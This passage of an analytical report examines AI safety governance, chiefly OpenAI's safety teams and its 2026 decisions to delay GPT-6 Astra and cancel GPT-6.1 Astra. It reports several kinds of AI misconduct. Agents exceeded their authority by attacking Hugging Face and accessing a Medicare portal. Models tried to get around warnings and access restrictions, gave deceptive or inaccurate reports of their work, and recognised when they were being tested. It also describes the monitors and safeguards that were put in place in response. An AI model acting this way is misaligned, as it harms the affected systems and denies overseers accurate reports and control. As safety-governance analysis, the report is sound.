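| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to February 2026 | Keeping OpenAI's work true to its mission, and explaining that mission | None known | Members took other jobs at OpenAI |
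| Preparedness, since 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Its results go to the Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff divide it by subject; OpenAI says the team still exists |

### Teams that worked away from launches

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. A company can weaken a research team by limiting its computing power, even without closing it.

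Lawfare argued that Leike's and Sutskever's departures made it harder to see the fight over Altman six months earlier as ordinary corporate politics, because researchers worried about AI risk arguably had no better place to work. This is a fair reading of Leike's departure, since he explained his reasons publicly. Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence about safety because he had recently been on the losing side of that fight.

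Within weeks of the Superalignment team's dissolution, Altman announced the Safety and Security Committee, which he would at first lead himself. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as having the same task as the dissolved team. But the team did research and had no known say over launches, while the committee oversees launches and can now halt one. Measured by veto power, OpenAI's safety gate became stronger in 2024, though the company lost some of the people best able to advise the committee on when to use that power.

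OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leadership would not find this controversial. If he was right, the team had done its job of informing the leaders, but they had kept working toward AGI anyway.

Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage also complained of growing limits on what he could publish. He hoped to be more persuasive from outside because people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish.

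The third team, Mission Alignment, had seven members. According to Tech Brew (2026), its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and said the team's research was "wrapping up". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the other members had moved to new roles.

Accounts differ on what the Mission Alignment team did. Ropek quotes a company description about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical work on models. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI set the team up to communicate the company's goals to staff and the public. If that was most of its work, closing the team had little effect on release decisions.

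### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

OpenAI's Preparedness team was much more involved in launches. Its staff ran the one-week tests of GPT-4o in 2024, and had already persuaded the company's leaders to keep an earlier version ready in case the final one failed. This gave the team real influence, but others made the release decision.

The Preparedness team's influence may have depended partly on who led it. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

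In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that this came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

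*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior staff who are each responsible for one subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Safety could suffer if nobody is left to consider the risks together. Suppose that each of three subject leaders accepts any model with less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster in their own field. A model with a 0.8% chance in each field would satisfy all three, although its total chance would be about 2.4%. The Safety Advisory Group could add up the risks, since its job is to review the results in every category, but it would do so less reliably if no single team prepared the evidence for it.

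The reorganisation did not end OpenAI's willingness to hold back a model, because the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

### How a body without a veto can affect a decision

In the earlier calculation, a company without rivals blocks a model if the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is greater than *C*, the cost of delay. People without a veto can add a cost of their own, *R*, which is what the company would lose by overriding them. It might lose staff, customers or its good name. The company then blocks the model if

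*p* × *H* + *R* > *C*.

Suppose *H* is 100, *C* is 3, and executives put *p* at 2%. With no objectors, the expected harm is 2, which is less than *C*, so they launch the model. A safety team could change the decision by supplying evidence. If it used test results to persuade the executives that *p* was 4%, the expected harm would be 4, which is more than *C*, and they would hold the model back.

Advisers who threatened to resign or speak out could get the same result without changing anyone's mind about the danger, as long as the executives expected a loss of more than 1.

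Delaying a launch affects the decision less directly than vetoing it. If a reviewer gets another month of testing, the launch can still go ahead, but other people have that month to find evidence or raise objections. The delay can also make a launch more likely, for instance if the tests find nothing or a rival releases a similar model first.

A reviewer with a veto could block the model at a *p* of 2% whatever the executives thought. A reviewer without one has to persuade the executives, and what persuades them depends on what they care about. Evidence of harm to people outside the company will not move a chief executive who considers only the company's losses, and a threat to resign will not move one who would be glad to see the reviewer leave.

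### Evidence that product staff could leave aside

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ChatGPT use and found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers then suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that product staff set the idea aside for months. They returned to it after reports of severe harm to some users.

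Even if the critics were right about the study, a break reminder would reduce use only slightly, so it does not need strong evidence. If the company's loss from reduced use were 0.1 and the harm prevented were 100 in the same units, the reminder would be worth having at any chance of preventing that harm above 0.1%. The researchers had enough evidence to justify a reminder, but they had no way to make the product staff respond to that evidence.

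### Three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni supplied evidence about OpenAI's models, but none is known to have had a veto over a release. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI asked to examine it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

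Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak had tried to find out why this had become harder with the Astra models.

News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) but did not disclose what each person had done.

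Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues said that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with executives and board members. He said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

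Wang's case instead involved an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the model's security on 1 September.

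The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers' account is specific, but they have an obvious interest in being believed. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, but its statements are too general for outsiders to check. Both sides accept that sensitive information was involved, and they mainly disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI's written policies from September, and any messages in which managers approved Balesni's work, would probably resolve much of the dispute.

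The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may avoid contact that the company would allow, which would reduce the evidence reaching the people who do have a veto. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is true.

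They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict other auditors' access. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

### The well-being council and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025) introduced a group of outside researchers, in fields such as psychology and child development, who would advise the company on mental health and ask questions. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

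Some of their advice had already had an effect. OpenAI had consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Both questions were about how to carry out a plan, and OpenAI had little reason to resist the answers.

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, a plan known as "adult mode", on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would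 find ways around the age checks.

OpenAI did not shelve the plan until late March, citing a lack of long-term research. The plan also had several practical problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes involving incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

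The age checks were not reliable enough either. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have let through 12 million of them. The Next Web puts the overall error rate slightly lower, at about 10%.

Investors may have mattered more than the council. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. In the formula, *C* was small because OpenAI would lose little revenue by waiting, while *R* included the possible anger of investors whose money it needed. The case is therefore weak evidence that the advisers could have stopped a product that executives and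 investors both badly wanted.

A launch delay made the advisers' objection much more useful. Altman had first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, but OpenAI then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. If the company had kept to the December date, adult mode would already have been in use when OpenAI briefed the council in January, and the council would have had to argue for withdrawing it. The delay also gave investors and staff more time to object.

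By September 2026, OpenAI still had no launch date for adult content in ChatGPT, which continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). A veto in January would have had the same result so far, but OpenAI can revive the plan even if the council still objects.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. In spring 2022, the company asked the board about a small pilot of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used them only where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Because it knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

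Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then made a much bigger proposal on 2 June 2022, just over a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. He wanted to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, with AI-powered surveillance helping to activate them. The board had pleaded with him to hold back. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith believed the drones could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea.

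Nine members announced their resignation on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They were resigning because the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not. That person presumably objected to the new plan or to the way Axon had announced it, rather than to all Taser drones.

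Axon paused the project at almost the same time as the nine resignations. The resignations very likely contributed, because they turned an internal disagreement into national news and showed Axon's customers that its own advisers no longer trusted it, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the wider public criticism. Axon also had little to lose by pausing, since the drone was still only an idea. If police departments had already ordered it, the resignations might not have stopped it.

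Axon paused work on the idea but did not promise to abandon it. Smith said that Axon would consult more widely, and the company replaced the old board with a new advisory council on ethics and equity. Former board members later published a report accusing Axon of breaking its promise to consult them.

Axon also returned to facial recognition. The company had ruled it out for its body cameras in 2019, after the old board advised against it, and the resigning members listed this among their successes. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise people on a watch list. The advisory board's influence lasted only as long as Axon chose to follow its advice, whereas a board with a lasting veto could have insisted on being asked first.

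The members wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning, which they could use to inform the public and lawmakers. By resigning, they lost that view and could no longer threaten to resign over the next product.

Resignation also works better when people act together. In the example above, the executives would hold back the model if they expected to lose more than 1 by overriding the objectors. If they lost 0.25 from each resignation, it would take five advisers to change the decision, and each would need some assurance that the others would also resign. Axon's board met regularly and had just voted on the drone, so its members already knew roughly who agreed with them. Brundage, one of the nine, later left OpenAI at a time of many separate departures. Those departures seem to have put much less pressure on the company than the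 threat by more than 700 employees to leave together in 2023.

### Moving safety staff into product teams

Companies that close a safety team often say its work will continue inside other teams. There is a good case for this arrangement. A specialist who works with engineers every day sees a design before anybody has fixed a launch date, when a change may take only an afternoon. A separate team may not hear of it until the last week before launch. The specialist also knows how the product works and can arrange a small fix without writing a report to another department. OpenAI's break reminder might have reached users sooner if one of the researchers who proposed it had belonged to the product team.

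Safety specialists are in a weak position if they report to a manager who wants to launch. This matters a great deal when fixing a problem would delay the launch, but little when the fix is easy, because the manager will usually be grateful to hear about the problem.

Suppose a product has 100 safety problems, of which 80 are easy to fix and 20 would delay its release. Specialists inside the product team find 80% of the problems. They report 95% of the easy ones they find but only 30% of the ones that would cause a delay, because reporting those could hurt their careers. A separate safety team finds only 50% of the problems but reports 90% of both kinds it finds. These rates are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

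| Where the specialists work | Cheap problems reported | Expensive problems reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the product team | 61 | 5 | 66 |
| In a separate team | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Some in each, working independently | 69 | 12 | 81 |

Moving everyone into the product team raises the total number of problems reported from 45 to 66, which a company could honestly present as an improvement in safety. But the number of expensive problems reported falls from 9 to 5, and these are the problems a safety gate exists to catch. To match the separate team, specialists inside the product team would have to report about 56% of the expensive problems they found. Keeping people in both teams works best but requires more staff.

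The cases partly support this picture. In 2025, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, noticed the new version's excessive praise before launch, so closeness to the product helped people find the problem but not stop the update. For GPT-4o, the Preparedness team began planning weeks before the launch and secured a fallback, which weakens the claim that separate teams always arrive too late. After Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, it promised to bring in testers from outside the product team for high-risk systems, which suggests that it too saw a need for both inside and outside reviewers.

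Who decides a safety specialist's pay and promotion may matter more than which team the specialist works in. A company could place specialists in product teams but have a separate safety department decide their pay and promotion, and give them a direct route to someone who can stop a launch. According to OpenAI's description of Preparedness, the subject leaders have part of this protection because they report to the head of safety rather than to the manager of a product.

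However, OpenAI also merged its safety and research departments under one vice-president in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A person responsible for both departments can settle an argument between them quickly and with a good understanding of the technical details, but can also settle it before the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee learns of it.

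## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: one release delayed, one cancelled

Soon after merging its safety and research departments in July 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release two versions of Astra, its most capable model. It delayed GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, then released it with restricted cyber functions. It cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, 25 days after that release.

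| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cyberattack |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
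| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### How the July breach led to stricter gates

The breach happened when some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, the protections that apply when customers use its models, as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the weak point was the control of internal testing, which a veto over release does not improve.

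In response, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then approved jobs to resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this pause on 18 August, smaller-scale training had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

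OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the breach. It had previously concentrated on staff's coding agents and the biggest training runs. It then began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

One of the new rules changed the default to pausing when staff can't rule out a serious alarm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, in the earlier example of a model already on sale, a disagreement left the model on the market.

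An agent that can attack another company's network can still do a lot in an hour. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The slowest step is therefore deciding to give the order.

### What the Critical rating required

OpenAI's staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating more than three weeks later.

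No outside body appears to have had a veto. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration about its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release.

The evidence for the Critical rating was open to some dispute. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that last finding to justify a lower rating,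 but it chose the higher one, which required more work before launch.

OpenAI concluded that, both during development and after release, its safeguards had to cover the risk that a malicious user might use Astra to attack well-protected systems and the risk that Astra might take a harmful action nobody had asked for.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, about three in five attackers would succeed within ten attempts. Refusals alone would therefore have been a weak barrier, and OpenAI added several others:

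- classifiers that examine the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer while another system checks it
- stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk
- restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its instructions and monitored customers' agents with a system like the one it used internally. The system can pause or end a task, but it runs while the agent works, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor.

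OpenAI also based a new test on the July breach. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second target in the surrounding infrastructure, which a model could attack to cheat even though it was outside the assignment. Without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of trials, and Astra never did. Astra was less reliable in simulated office work, where it tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for Sol.

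### Why 27 days were enough

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its August warning. It hadn't announced a launch date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. The safety work also took longer than those 27 days, because OpenAI had been strengthening its research systems since the breach and its cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model treated as High in that category.

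Much of the improvement in Astra's behaviour came from long-running alignment research. OpenAI built some of its new tests only after it had finished training the model, so it did not have to design a new training method in August. The longest pause mostly affected later models. OpenAI held back large training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the biggest on 28 August, six days before the launch.

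OpenAI also saved time by limiting what it released. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests of whether Astra would build a working demonstration of a software flaw, it completed 2.4% of requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. On the line of risk described earlier, OpenAI moved the proposed release to a lower level instead of waiting until it could safely release everything.

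The restriction had a commercial cost. Fortune reported that OpenAI was relying on defensive cybersecurity for revenue, and that selling it was a top priority for Dali Rajic, the company's recently appointed chief revenue officer. The restriction also had a drawback for safety, because defenders could not use the model's full abilities to find weaknesses before attackers did.

Finishing quickly had drawbacks for customers, because a safeguard that is too strict is much quicker to build than one that stops only harmful requests. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and planned to reduce these false alarms after launch.

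The approval followed OpenAI's written rules, at least in outline. OpenAI reported in the system card that its internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. That account does not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report.

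There is some outside evidence that the safeguards were good enough. Four private companies tried to get around them and found no way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches had found new ways to get help with developing attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place. But six days after the launch, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

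### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards". The pause was still in force when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra eight days later.

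OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to do more demanding work with less human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model improved on "model laziness" but missed the company's standards for "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user" about its work. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

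The improvement and the failures may be connected. Jain said the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when an agent is looking for a bug, but it becomes dangerous if the agent also tries to get around a refused permission.

The two failures also make each other worse. A user can undo the damage and tighten an agent's permissions if the agent honestly reports that it exceeded its instructions, but may never find out if the report is inaccurate.

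Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He warned that agents working in groups could amplify each other's failures to respect boundaries. He also noted that the public information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. His comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

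A restricted release would have been a poor solution this time. A tendency to exceed instructions can affect almost any task an agent does, so OpenAI had no obvious part of the product to remove. With GPT-6 Astra, it could withhold the most dangerous cyber functions and sell the rest.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Stanciuc reported that OpenAI would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one. OpenAI still released another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and whether it deceives users.

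### Who made the decision

It is not public who decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the SSC or the board took part. Jain explained the decision but did not claim to have made it. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, which suggests that the objection started with them but does not show whose agreement the launch needed.

OpenAI's written rules give the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) probably had a reason to be involved, because unauthorised action is one of the two dangers OpenAI must guard against in a model with Critical cyber capability. This assumes that GPT-6.1 Astra had the same rating as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed.

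Information about the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is lacking partly because OpenAI issues a system card when it releases a model. It doesn't appear to have issued one for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders don't have the model's scores, the standard it had to meet or an account of the approval process, though they have much of this for GPT-6 Astra. A refusal is usually better evidence of who holds a veto than an approval is, so this practice leaves the most informative cases poorly documented.

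Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop a release but said that there should be a way to determine how such decisions were made, and that they should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, a senior lecturer at the University of Sheffield, did not dispute the cancellation but called it "one small step" and argued that governments, not AI companies, should set the rules.

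### Five explanations for the cancellation

In the earlier calculation, a company without rivals holds back a model if the expected harm, *p* × *H*, plus the cost of overriding objections, *R*, exceeds the cost of delay, *C*. The explanations for the cancellation concern different terms in this calculation, so several can be true at once.

The simplest explanation is that the safety gate worked. OpenAI tested the model before launch, found that it missed two standards, and acted on the results. In 2025, the company had also promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a possible reason to block a launch. Jain gave a fairly specific explanation and admitted faults in a product line that OpenAI was still selling. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had set the standards before it saw the results.

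Recent incidents probably made OpenAI take the results more seriously. One of its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and others had breached Hugging Face in July. A year earlier, a test result showing that a model exceeded its authority might have seemed minor, but by September OpenAI had seen what such behaviour could lead to. This raised its estimate of *p* × *H*. It also raised *R*, because another incident would look much worse if OpenAI had ignored a warning from its own tests. The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the working gate, since OpenAI had built parts of the gate in response to the Hugging Face breach.

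The evidence that legal exposure influenced the decision is weaker. Florida and several families were already suing OpenAI, and releasing a model it knew was more deceptive would have given future plaintiffs a strong argument. However, the eight-state lawsuit came in October, after the cancellation, and neither Stanciuc nor Beaumont mentions legal advice. Fear of lawsuits may have added to *R*, but nothing public shows that it changed the decision.

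The refusal was much easier because OpenAI already had a good model on sale. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and was in heavy demand. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the computing capacity for existing subscribers. Since OpenAI was already turning customers away, it had less to lose by postponing a better model.

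GPT-6 Astra served the same purpose as the fallback that the preparedness team had arranged for GPT-4o in 2024, but it was already on the market. The argument would be weaker if GPT-6.1 Astra had needed much less computing capacity, since releasing it could then have eased the shortage.

Siddiqui reported that at a recent staff meeting Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a pause with other companies. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others also publicly called for slower development that month. OpenAI could have expected its own restraint to achieve more if competitors had promised to hold back similar models, but a general call to slow down doesn't commit them to that. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch.

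Altman's call for caution may have mattered more for OpenAI's reputation. The cancellation became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference. If OpenAI had launched a more deceptive model soon afterwards, his call would have been hard to take seriously. The timing is weak evidence that the cancellation was a publicity exercise, though, because The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it.

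Most likely, the tests gave OpenAI a good reason to refuse release, and GPT-6 Astra meant that it would lose little by refusing. The cancellation is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results when it has little to lose than that it would do so however much it stood to lose.

Delaying GPT-6 Astra was probably harder commercially than cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's best alternative to GPT-6 Astra was the much weaker Sol. OpenAI looked for a form of release that it could approve and found one within 27 days. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since restricting access could reduce the danger from GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills but not from its successor's unreliable behaviour. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, no good predecessor and a rival about to overtake it would test the safety gate more strictly.

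### What changed before GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship model. According to OpenAI, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

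GPT-6 Astra's original deception tests covered false claims about coding work and failures to admit that a search tool was unavailable. By 7 October, OpenAI was also using a more specific test for one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The test, called "Blocker Deception", checks whether a model is honest about obstacles it met during its work. It appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for two other models, and in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

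OpenAI also changed the controls on its models. It ended its training pause on 1 October and now runs frontier training without live internet access. On the day of the cancellation, it published early guidelines for safety cases in training. It also strengthened monitoring for GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. These measures reduce the harm a badly behaved model can do, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better than the cancelled model.

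OpenAI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are mixed. The model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents' work, which suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem of exceeding instructions. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The second standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed concerned a similar problem, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway.

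One innocent explanation is that leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of completed work, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have left out obstacles only slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra. Alternatively, OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Cancelling two flagship models in a row would have hurt it more than cancelling one, especially when the second was so much cheaper to use. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

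Mowshowitz is more worried about the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered "pretty misaligned". He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, so its good results are less reliable evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

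Judging each model against the last can also let standards slip gradually. If OpenAI tolerated a 10% rise in the rate of misleading reports with each release, the rate would be 61% higher after five, although no single increase looked alarming. A fixed limit, published before testing began, would prevent this and let outsiders check whether the company had kept to it.

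## Anthropic's release thresholds and their revision, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI hasn't published the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, but Anthropic publishes its thresholds and a log of changes to them, so readers can see when the company lowers a requirement and what reason it gives. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer apply the requirements and also propose changes to them. The board must approve these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

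### The original promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists and other attackers without a state's resources.

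Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from 14 May 2025, set four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help someone with a basic science background to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | ASL-3 |
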